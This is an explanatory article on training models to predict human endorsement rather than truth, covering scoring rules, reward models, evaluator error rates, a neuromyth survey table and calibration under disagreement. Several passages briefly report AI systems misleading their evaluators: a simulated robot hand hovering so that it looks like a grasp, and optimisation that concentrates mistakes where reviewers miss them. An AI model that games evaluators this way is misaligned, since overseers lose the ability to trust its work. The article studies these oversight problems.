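# Training models to predict human endorsement rather than truth

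## What does it mean to predict endorsement instead of truth?

Endorsement prediction is a training objective in which an AI model estimates how likely people are to accept a claim, or a step in an argument, as correct. A more familiar objective is to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and the two estimates can be very different. For example, the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains is false but sounds plausible. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives it as an example of a human misconception that GPT-3, an early language model, repeated. Suppose that 60 in 100 adults would mark the claim as correct in a survey that gave them no time to look it up. A well-informed model could then estimate a 0.60 chance that a randomly chosen adult accepts the claim and a 0.01 chance that it is true (both figures are invented). Both can be good estimates because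 they concern different events.

The evaluator is the person, panel or procedure whose verdict the model predicts; here it is an adult filling in a survey. An endorsement, which many sources call approval, is the evaluator's verdict that a claim is right or a step is acceptable, such as a tick in the box marked "correct". The endorsement probability, *e*, is the probability that an evaluator drawn from a stated group, under stated conditions, would endorse the claim or step. The truth probability, *t*, is the probability that the claim is true, given what the model has been shown. For the brain claim, *e* is 0.60 and *t* is 0.01.

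A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which event it is predicting. If a model gives each of a hundred popular myths a probability of 0.60, and people accept the myths about 60% of the time, it is calibrated for endorsement but badly calibrated for truth, because all the myths are false.

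Trainers obtain calibrated forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts whose expected score is best when the forecaster reports its actual probability. Squared error is one such rule. If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The rule works for any event, so the choice of event settles what the model learns. If the trainer records whether a surveyed adult endorsed the brain claim, a report of 0.60 costs 0.24 on average and a report of 0.01 costs about 0.59. If the trainer records whether the claim is true, the report of 0.01 costs 0.0001 and the report of 0.60 costs 0.36. An identical rule, applied to an identical claim, rewards opposite answers.

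### Reward models

In practice, human verdicts usually enter training through a reward model: a model that researchers fit to human verdicts and whose score they then use to train another model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), show the procedure in a simple form. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and marked which clip they preferred. A neural network gave each clip a score, and the researchers converted the two scores into a predicted probability that the contractor would prefer clip A:

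P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)].

So a lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison. The researchers trained the network to minimise log loss, another proper scoring rule, between these predictions and the contractors' choices. To allow for slips, they also assumed that a contractor answered at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, a second network, which controlled the robot or played the game, learned to maximise the predicted score.

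In the fitting stage, the model learns to predict whether the evaluator will endorse or reject the statement "A is better than B." The loss doesn't depend on whether the contractors were right, so researchers have to test correctness separately from agreement with human preferences. *DualEval* (2026) measures how often two reward models pick the answer that people preferred, and finds accuracies from 0.57 to 0.88 depending on the model and the subject. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also tests objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and code, and reports a score of 63.8 for one of its models on one such benchmark. The gap between these figures isn't meaningful because they come from different models and tasks.

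### Four conditions that fix the target

"People would endorse this" has no definite probability until someone specifies who the judges are, what information they have, how much they have thought about it, and whether they have seen the model's prediction. This is an old problem in AI alignment. *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on the alignment website Arbital, describes a machine that picks whichever action its human operator would consider good "upon reflection", and points out that a formal version needs definitions of both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

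It matters which judge a model learns to predict, even when the judges perform the same task. *TIGER* (2026), a study of tailored research ideas, trained a separate reward model on each judge's ratings. The reward model trained on the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, beat one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's by 9 percentage points when both were tested on Haiku's ratings. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, the advantage was 8 points. These judges are AI models, so the figures don't show how much people differ. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, reports that the link between crowd workers' assessments and expert fact-checkers' verdicts is less direct than earlier work had assumed, though a simple linear model captures part of it. A model that predicts the crowd well may therefore predict the experts poorly.

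The same evaluator can reach a different verdict after reading different information. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) let AI models revise their answers after seeing other models' answers, and measured on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly the revised answers supported a particular wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average was 0.14 when the models saw no other answers, 0.09 when all the answers they saw were correct, and 0.33 when all of them were wrong. The evaluators were again machines, but an endorsement probability should still specify what the evaluator has read, because that information can more than double the probability.

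A person's judgment of a statement can change with more time to think and research. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* gives a hypothetical example in which Alice assesses a 2012 statement by the American politician Mitt Romney that his administration in Massachusetts had actually cut the size of government. She gives the statement a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 25% after nine minutes and 0% after days of research. Evans also presents pilot data from online participants who gave probabilities under increasingly long time limits. On estimation puzzles, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles, the quickest judgments were right 59% of the time and the slowest 79%. On political statements, where participants could search the web, the figures were 56% and 65%.

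Extra time also made the participants more confident. On the political statements, their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so the squared error of their probabilities tended to rise even though their verdicts improved. Anyone who predicts "the considered view" therefore has to specify whether they are predicting people's verdicts or their probabilities.

A forecast can change the verdicts it predicts if evaluators see it. Someone who learns that 60% of adults accept the brain claim might take the figure as a reason to accept the claim too, or might grow suspicious and look it up. Predicting verdicts is an ordinary forecasting problem when evaluators never see the number, but when they do, *e* depends on the number the model reports.

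In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a machine estimates how an overseer named Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to think. This unusually careful specification establishes who the judge is, what he knows and how long he has, but not whether he has seen the machine's estimate.

### From a quick verdict to unlimited reflection

Varying these conditions gives a range of targets, some of which take far more human time to label than others. One person's snap reaction is the quickest to collect. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so a few hours of human time were enough for a whole experiment.

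Asking a panel gives a share of endorsements, such as 60 out of 100, instead of a single reaction. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on how to supervise AI with fallible judges, similarly represents the human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. This helps to separate random errors, which average out as the sample grows, from systematic errors, which don't. If most adults sincerely believe the brain claim, a larger survey only gives a more precise estimate of how common the mistake is.

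Some of the judgments a model might predict take people hours or days. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a jury's decision, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading. It contrasts these with the clicks and likes from which a video site might learn what to recommend. A lecture that seems useful at first may prove full of errors after five hours of fact-checking, but collecting millions of five-hour evaluations is impractical. The researchers therefore collected a few slow judgments and many fast ones, and used the fast ones to help predict the slow ones. The target was still the individual's slow judgment rather than the truth. The attempt had limited success. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers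 had expected, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. They concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground.

The most idealised evaluators are hypothetical. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a person who has shed their biases, has access to all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as they like. This person's answer would be what philosophers call a reflective equilibrium. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* turns the idea into a definition. Someone spends a few days on a question with the help of an oracle, *J*, which instantly answers any other question they put to it. *R*(*J*) denotes the answers that people reach this way. If *R*(*J*) = *J*, so that a few more days of thought with the oracle's help would change nothing, then *J* represents their considered judgment. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated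 Volition* (2004) had applied a similar idealisation to the wishes of humanity as a whole, asking what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", as quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes current training on human feedback, in Yudkowsky's terms, as fitting a model to the supervisor's immediate and superficial wishes rather than their extrapolated wishes. Extrapolated wishes are what the supervisor would want if they knew more and thought longer.

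What a judge would endorse after unlimited reflection can still differ from the truth. Such reflection can in principle settle whether White has a winning strategy in chess, but, as Arbital points out, it cannot settle the weight of Mars unless the judge has the relevant measurements or can obtain them. Long reflection may also change the judge. The overseer Hugh gets a few hours rather than a few centuries, partly because someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. And since nobody can collect a verdict reached after unlimited reflection, a developer who aims at one must extrapolate from verdicts reached after less reflection.

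### Three uses of an endorsement probability

People discussing endorsement prediction often confuse three things a model can do with *e*: report it, maximise it, or answer factual questions as the evaluator would.

A model that reports *e* predicts how people would respond to a claim, for example that about 60% of adults would accept it, and a survey can check that prediction. Evans and colleagues suggest that users guard against misleading answers by asking AI systems for a similar prediction, namely whether the user would significantly change their mind after researching the topic for a day. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) instructs a model to simulate one participant and give that participant's probability that a claim is true. This is also a prediction about a person, but it concerns their confidence rather than their verdict, and someone who is 70% sure of a claim might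 endorse it every time.

Maximising *e* is a way of choosing outputs. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, researchers trained a reward model on human comparisons between plans for repairing harm that an AI agent had caused on a computer, then used it to select the highest-scoring plan. Paul Christiano's proposed approval-directed agents would choose every action by its predicted rating. Such systems give the user a plan without stating whether anyone would approve of it, and the selection rule does not ensure that the plan's factual claims match the model's own probability estimates. Selection also introduces a bias. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

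An evaluation simulator answers a factual question with whatever the evaluator would say. Asked how much of the brain people use, it replies "10%", which looks exactly like an ordinary assertion. Evans and colleagues call an AI system honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. If the model's own probability for the brain claim is 0.01, the reply fails both standards. The case is less clear if the model has no opinion of its own. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility that a system that learns from human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Such a system would not be lying, though its reply would still be false.

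Only the report makes clear what is being predicted. A reader who learns that 60% of adults would accept a claim about brains learns how adults would respond to the claim, not whether it is true.

### Why anyone would choose this target

Developers can collect verdicts where they cannot check the truth. A script can compute the answer to an estimation puzzle, but not whether a research plan is promising or a piece of advice is wise. Evans gives two replies to the objection that the target should simply be whether a statement is true. First, the judgments that ultimately matter depend partly on preferences, which are not objectively true or false. Second, even for political statements, the "true" and "false" labels in the dataset were the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, some of whom were wrong. On this view, much of what is called training on truth is training on the verdicts of slower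 and better-informed evaluators.

The drawback of this convenience is that evaluators are often least reliable on the questions nobody can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives four reasons why people may fail to give the right answer even where one exists: they are biased, they lack specialist knowledge, they cannot do enough computation, or the answer depends on the customs of a community they don't belong to. Judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. A developer could gather ten thousand lay verdicts on the case and train a model to predict the next one almost perfectly, but a patient deciding whether to sue would still need a lawyer and a doctor, because the people whose verdicts the model predicts may lack that knowledge.

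## How far can endorsement probability lie from the probability of truth?

The endorsement probability *e* and the probability of truth *t* can differ by as much as 1, which happens when every evaluator accepts a false claim (*e* = 1, *t* = 0) or rejects a true one (*e* = 0, *t* = 1). Collecting more verdicts doesn't close the gap, because the usual loss functions are minimized when the model predicts *e*, whatever *t* is.

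### What a model learns from verdicts

Suppose a trainer shows a model a claim, *x*, and records whether an evaluator endorses it. Under log loss, a model that reports probability *p* incurs a penalty of −log *p* if the evaluator endorses the claim and −log(1 − *p*) otherwise. With *e* = P(endorsed | *x*), the expected penalty is

L(*p*) = −*e* log *p* − (1 − *e*) log(1 − *p*),

and the slope of this curve is

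(*p* − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

The slope is negative when *p* is below *e* and positive when *p* is above *e*, so the penalty is smallest at *p* = *e*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a version of this proof. Squared error on a probability forecast, usually called the Brier score, is also smallest at *p* = *e*.

Neither result depends on the probability of truth. The same holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, under which only the honest report achieves the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that the expected score under such a rule is lowest at the conditional distribution of the recorded outcome given the inputs, which here is the probability of endorsement.

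More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of *e* more precise. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help either, because proper rules agree on the ideal forecast, although they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

### How evaluators' errors create the gap

Let *a* be the chance that an evaluator endorses the claim if it is true, and *b* the chance that they endorse it if it is false. Then

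*e* = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*b*.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use this identity to study training labels that are sometimes wrong, with error rates that can vary from item to item. Perfect evaluators have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which makes *e* equal to *t*. For everyone else, subtracting *t* from both sides gives the size of the gap:

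*e* − *t* = (1 − *t*)·*b* − *t*·(1 − *a*).

Accepting falsehoods raises *e* and rejecting truths lowers it, so the two kinds of error can cancel out, leaving *e* equal to *t*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider an AI judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. When fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, the judge accepts a larger share than are correct, and when more than 75% are correct, it accepts a smaller share. At exactly 75% the two shares match, even though the judge is wrong about 15% of the answers.

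For a plausible falsehood, the gap can be large. Suppose a model sees only a headline, while evaluators read the whole article, and that one in ten headlines of this kind is true. The true ones belong to dry, heavily qualified articles that convince half of their readers. The false ones belong to articles written to persuade, which convince 80%. So *t* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8 (all invented), and

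*e* = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77.

A model that reports 0.77 predicts the readers perfectly. As a forecast of truth, however, 0.77 has an expected Brier score of about 0.54. The best possible forecast, 0.1, has an expected score of 0.09, and reporting 0.77 instead adds (0.77 − 0.1)² = 0.449. Reporting 0.5 for every headline, which requires no knowledge, would give a better score of 0.25.

### The same endorsement figure fits any truth probability

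Someone who knows *a* and *b* can work backwards from *e*:

*t* = (*e* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

For the headlines, this gives (0.77 − 0.8)/(0.5 − 0.8) = 0.1, as it should. But suppose the readers were careful fact-checkers, with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2. The same *e* of 0.77 would then give *t* = 0.57/0.75 = 0.76. The model outputs 0.77 in both cases, although the headlines are usually false in the first and usually true in the second.

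Without any information about *a* and *b*, an endorsement probability places no limits on *t*. If evaluators would give the same verdicts whether or not the claim was true, *a* and *b* both equal *e*, and the identity holds for every value of *t*. Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that our galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars. The share of hunter-gatherers who would accept this claim would presumably be the same if the galaxy had only a tenth as many stars.

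Statisticians call this an identification problem because even unlimited data of the available kind couldn't determine the quantity of interest. Partial knowledge of the error rates narrows the range. If a trainer knows that evaluators endorse at least 90% of true claims like this one and at most 20% of false ones, and *e* is 0.77, then *t* is between about 0.71 and 0.86.

The calculation divides by *a* − *b*, so when evaluators barely distinguish truth from falsehood, a small error in *e* produces a large error in *t*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this difference as Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality, and warns that the correction is unstable when J is small. With *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.45, an error of 0.02 in *e* changes the inferred *t* by 0.20.

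Measuring *a* and *b* requires some items whose truth is known. Lee and colleagues use such a set to correct the average score that an AI judge gives to a batch of answers. In one of their examples, the judge has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3 and accepts 30% of the batch. They need about 200 items of known status to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1, however many answers the judge has marked. They also treat human verdicts as the truth, so their procedure uses a machine's endorsements to estimate people's endorsements. Estimating the share of answers that are true would also require the human error rates.

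A correction that works for a batch can fail badly for a single claim. Suppose the trainer measures *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2 on a mixed set of claims, then applies these figures to the persuasive headlines. The formula gives 0.76, when the right answer is 0.1. The trainer needs error rates for each item, or at least for each kind of item. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that rates which vary by item can't be identified without further assumptions. They assume that similar items have similar error rates, since people tend to confuse similar-looking things in similar ways.

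Several verdicts on each item can substitute for some of this knowledge. *InstanT* (2023) presents a theorem that three informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify its error rates. A yes-or-no verdict is informative if *a* and *b* differ. The labels must also be independent, so three people who trusted the same misleading article don't provide three independent labels. Even then, votes alone can't identify which group of claims is true. Headlines with *t* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8 produce the same pattern of votes as headlines with *t* = 0.9, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5. Methods that recover truth from votes therefore need some outside reason to trust the voters. Menon and colleagues and Lee and colleagues assume that *a* is greater than *b*, which excludes the persuasive headlines.

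The same problem arises when developers try to infer what people value. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Their approval alone doesn't show whether they liked grasping or hovering, but a developer who knows they believed they saw a grasp can attribute the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré prove that feedback leaves some ambiguity about the evaluator's values, which disappears if the developer's model of the evaluator's beliefs is rich enough. They accept that nobody can specify these beliefs exactly, and propose using AI models to approximate them.

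### When the two probabilities rank claims differently

Someone deciding which claims to check first may only need to rank them by *t*. The identity is equivalent to *e* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)·*t*, so if *a* and *b* are the same for every claim, *e* changes linearly with *t*. Ranking by *e* then gives the same order as ranking by *t* if *a* is larger than *b*, and the reverse order if *b* is larger. Among the persuasive articles, a headline with a 0.9 chance of being true would have an *e* of 0.53, against 0.77 for one with a 0.1 chance.

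Rankings can also go wrong when evaluators are better than chance on every claim but find some claims harder than others. Suppose evaluators are wrong 40% of the time about a technical claim, whether it is true or false, and 5% of the time about an everyday one. A technical claim with a *t* of 0.95 then has an *e* of 0.59, while an everyday claim with a *t* of 0.80 has an *e* of 0.77. The claim that is more likely to be true gets the lower endorsement probability, mainly because it is harder to judge.

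Both claims still fall on the correct side of 0.5. Menon and colleagues prove that this always happens when evaluators are equally likely to err on the true and false versions of a claim, and err less than half the time. The guarantee applies only to a threshold of 0.5. A trainer who wants claims with at least a 0.9 chance of being true must require an *e* of at least 0.86 where the error rate is 5%, but only 0.58 where it is 40%.

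Menon and colleagues also give conditions under which endorsement probability ranks all claims in the same order as probability of truth. Roughly, evaluators must make the most mistakes on claims whose truth is really uncertain, and fewer as *t* approaches 0 or 1. The difference between the two error rates must also meet a condition, which holds if they are equal. To test learning under this kind of error, the researchers randomly flipped labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, more often for images that were hard to tell apart. With 30% of the training labels flipped, one of their models still classified 96% of the test images correctly.

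Popular misconceptions don't fit this pattern. An informed person has almost no doubt that the claim that we use only 10% of our brains is false, so *t* is close to 0. The conditions require mistakes to be rare when *t* is that low, but many people accept the claim.

### A table of real claims

*Dispelling the Myth* reports an online survey from 2014 and 2015 in which Americans marked 32 statements about the brain and learning as true or false. The respondents, who had at least some college education, included 3,045 members of the general public and 234 people who had taken many courses on the brain. The table uses these two groups' answers to seven of the statements, some of which are slightly shortened. The last column gives the squared error that would result if a model predicted each group's endorsement rate exactly and someone read its prediction for the public as the probability that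 the statement is true.

| Statement | Survey's answer | *e*, general public | *e*, many brain courses | Squared error as a truth forecast (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learn better when taught in their preferred learning style | False | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia | False | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Boys have bigger brains than girls, on average | True | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
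| We only use 10% of our brain | False | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| When a brain region is damaged, other parts can take up its function | True | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| We use our brains 24 hours a day | True | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.004 |
| When we sleep, the brain shuts down | False | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The model is perfectly calibrated to the public's verdicts but forecasts truth poorly. Only two of the four statements with an *e* above 0.7 are true, and the average squared error against the truth is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 0.5. Predicting the verdicts of people who had taken many courses on the brain lowers the error to 0.16, although even most of them believed in learning styles.

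This selection overstates how often the public is wrong. On the 25 statements outside the survey's list of seven classic myths, the public's average error rate was 24%. A model that predicts endorsement can therefore look reasonably truthful on a broad test and still be confidently wrong about particular claims.

The figures also depend heavily on who answers. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* (Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 269 university teachers in Ecuador and found that 73% agreed that people use only a small part of the brain, about twice the share of Americans who accepted the 10% claim. The wording differed, and neither sample was representative of its country, so the figures don't measure a national difference. But a model trained on one group's answers would have predicted the other group's answers poorly.

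Both research teams had trouble deciding what counted as a correct answer. The researchers behind the American survey classed as false a statement that short coordination exercises can improve the integration of the brain's hemispheres, but 81% of the people with the most training accepted it. The researchers suspected that the wording had confused people and left the item out of their myth score. Pesantez Aviles and colleagues did not score six of their 21 statements, including one about drinking more water, because each was too broad to be simply true or false.

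### Disagreement without error

The identity assumes that a claim is either true or false and that anyone who says otherwise is mistaken. This assumption fits the brain claim, but people can disagree about other claims without anyone being wrong.

Endorsement probability and the probability of truth sometimes measure different things. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Suppose 80 of 100 readers take this to mean that the bird can talk, and the other 20 that the cage can. An *e* of 0.80 then measures how people parse the sentence, and there is no single *t* to compare it with until someone chooses a reading.

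Vague words cause a different problem. Half of a panel might call a 20-kilogram dog "large" and half might not, even though everyone can see the dog and knows its weight. No further fact about the dog would settle the matter. Here an *e* of 0.5 describes how people use the word, and forcing the answer to "true" or "false" would discard that information.

Chew and colleagues use a model in which the true label can differ from one person to another, as it may on questions of taste. A "dislike" click on coriander is an error if the person likes coriander and clicked by accident, but not if they dislike it. If half of a population likes coriander, an *e* of 0.5 is accurate for the population but doesn't help predict whether a particular person likes it.

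Chew and colleagues separate these cases from ordinary mistakes, which also have different causes. Two people may both misjudge a claim because it is confusingly worded. A person with medical training may consistently accept a true claim about vitamin D that someone else consistently rejects. A tired person may say that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then deny it an hour later. The researchers found evidence of all three kinds of variation in a dataset in which several people had judged whether one sentence followed from another.

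The share of disagreement caused by error depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI responses. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. People may reasonably differ over whether a short answer is better than a thorough one, so the error share shouldn't be applied to factual claims.

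The difference between endorsement and truth matters even for models meant to estimate truth. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, partly on human judgments of likelihood, to estimate the probability that a statement is true in a given context. They note an ongoing debate over whether the spread of such judgments reflects real uncertainty or noisy labels. An output of 0.5 from a model trained this way could mean that the evidence is balanced, that half of the annotators were mistaken, or that the statement was vague.

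### Asking about facts and asking about rules

People's judgments about whether something breaks a rule can also differ from their judgments about the facts the rule mentions. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers assembled 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

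One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a participant had ticked any of the three features. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Twenty participants assessed each item under each procedure. If judging a violation only meant spotting the features and applying the rule, the two procedures should have given similar results.

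Participants who judged the facts produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, the difference was statistically significant on 38% of individual items, and on 63% of those where participants disagreed most about the facts.

The researchers' "any of the three" rule can't fully explain the result, even though a single careless tick was enough to create a violation. Participants who were judging violations also ticked the features themselves less often, for 11 of the 12 features. Missing context doesn't explain it either. When the researchers told a third group what the judgments were for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, its answers still differed from those of the people judging violations.

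Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are more reluctant to make a false accusation than a factual error. In simple decision theory, if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, a person should report a violation whenever they think it more likely than not. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, they should report one only when they are more than 75% sure. Their beliefs about the meal could be the same in both cases, but *e* would be lower in the second.

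The choice of question also affects models trained on the answers. The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of violations. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. A specification of *e* must therefore include the exact question that evaluators answer. A model could predict answers to "Is this meal high in sugar?" perfectly and still be too strict when a school uses it to enforce a policy.

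It isn't obvious which set of answers is correct. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before applying a rule, or reach a judgment and then give reasons for it, as they note courts and government agencies often do. Their codes were fictional and their participants came from a single website, so the gap may be larger or smaller among trained officials whose decisions have real consequences.

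### When agreement makes a claim true

In the meal study, a school might reply that a meal breaks the policy if a properly run panel would say so. The panel's verdict would then partly determine the right answer. Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if its correct use depends on how suitable people would respond in suitable conditions. Colour is a standard example. On this account, a tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal vision in ordinary daylight.

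Even for response-dependent concepts, *e* and *t* usually differ. Suppose that 60% of British adults would laugh at a certain joke. The claim that most British adults would laugh at it is then true, because more than half would laugh, and a model given this figure should assign the claim a probability close to 1 rather than 0.60. People can also be wrong about one another's responses. If nearly everyone privately finds the joke funny but assumes that others would be offended, few survey respondents might agree that most people would laugh, so *e* could be low even though the claim is true.

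The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce extended the link between agreement and truth to every subject. In his 1878 essay *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, he described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". If Peirce was right, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 for people at the end of inquiry, so their endorsement probability equals *t* by definition. Today's evaluators could still be unreliable, because their verdicts would only be evidence of what inquirers will eventually conclude. People who believe in learning styles, for example, would be wrong if further research would change their minds.

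A common objection is that some facts leave no trace. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but it is hard to see how any investigation could now find out which. Peirce anticipated this problem and replied that nobody can be sure a question would stay unanswered if research continued long enough.

Inquirers might also all agree on something false. Cosmologists expect the expansion of the universe to carry distant galaxies out of view in the very far future. Astronomers who evolved after that point could do everything right, share all their data and unanimously conclude that theirs was the only galaxy that had ever existed. More time wouldn't help them, because the evidence would be gone.

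A defender of Peirce can answer that these astronomers aren't ideal inquirers, since they lack evidence that earlier observers had. But if "ideal" inquirers have whatever they need to reach the truth, they trivially agree on it, and the definition gives no guidance on whose verdicts to collect. If "ideal" means a standard people could specify, such as honest experts with a century to work and access to every surviving record, the inquirers could be wrong. Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about institutions that might one day judge whether AI systems' statements are true. They argue that any mechanism people can specify will make some errors, and that treating one as the final authority could make those errors harder to correct.

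## How well do models predict human verdicts, and do those verdicts track truth?

A model trained on verdicts can end up far from the truth because it predicts people badly or because the people are wrong. If the model reports *p* for a claim, then

|*p* − *t*| ≤ |*p* − *e*| + |*e* − *t*|.

Better training shrinks only the gap between *p* and *e*. Machine learning research studies this gap by comparing models with crowds, while misinformation research studies the gap between *e* and the truth by comparing crowds with professional fact-checkers.

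### Comparing predicted votes with real ones

Researchers test an endorsement predictor by collecting several verdicts on each item and comparing the votes with the model's forecast. Suppose 100 people read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first. Sixty say it does, 30 say it might and 10 say it can't. The model predicted 50%, 40% and 10%. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.10, so ten votes would have to change for the forecast to be exact. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.02. The log loss is 0.92, but even a perfect forecast would score 0.90, because log loss also includes the disagreement among the readers.

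When each item has few votes, much of a model's measured error is sampling noise. If 60% of a population would endorse a claim, the share in a random sample of five people typically differs from that figure by about 22 percentage points. With a sample of 100, the difference is typically about 5 points. Even a model that predicted the population share exactly would seem to make errors when researchers compared its predictions with five votes.

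Total variation distance also rewards overconfidence when votes are scarce. If 60% of people endorse a claim, a forecast of 0.60 differs from a single random vote by 0.48 on average, while a forecast of 1 differs by only 0.40. The Brier score and log loss avoid this because they are proper scoring rules.

Calibration is a weaker test than any of these scores. Suppose everybody accepts half of the claims in a test and nobody accepts the other half. A model that always answers 0.50 is perfectly calibrated for endorsement, yet its prediction is off by 0.50 on every claim.

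### Why a perfect predictor can look miscalibrated

Researchers usually measure a classifier's calibration with the expected calibration error. They group the model's answers by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. When annotators disagree about an item, the answer most of them chose usually counts as correct.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority vote makes no sense for items on which people really differ. Its example is an oracle that reports the exact vote split for every item. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever the vote is split. The measure therefore classes the oracle as underconfident, even though it predicts people's votes perfectly.

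The researchers demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another. The oracle had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model, looked better with an error of 0.14, even though it picked the majority's answer only 74% of the time. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because ChaosNLI contains only items that had split an earlier panel of five.

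Temperature scaling, a standard repair, also helped less than it seemed to. It divides a model's raw scores by a single number, which makes all its predictions more or less extreme. This cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its forecasts and the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance for each item, along with whether the model ranks the answers in the same order as people and whether it spreads probability across them as widely as people spread their votes.

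The dispute is partly about which event the model is predicting. An oracle output of 0.60 means that a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of giving this answer. The usual measure instead checks whether most people give it, and the oracle's output for that event would be 1.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism but still use calibration error. They change the event being predicted to a label drawn at random from each item's human votes, and average the error over 100 draws. An oracle that reports the vote split passes this test.

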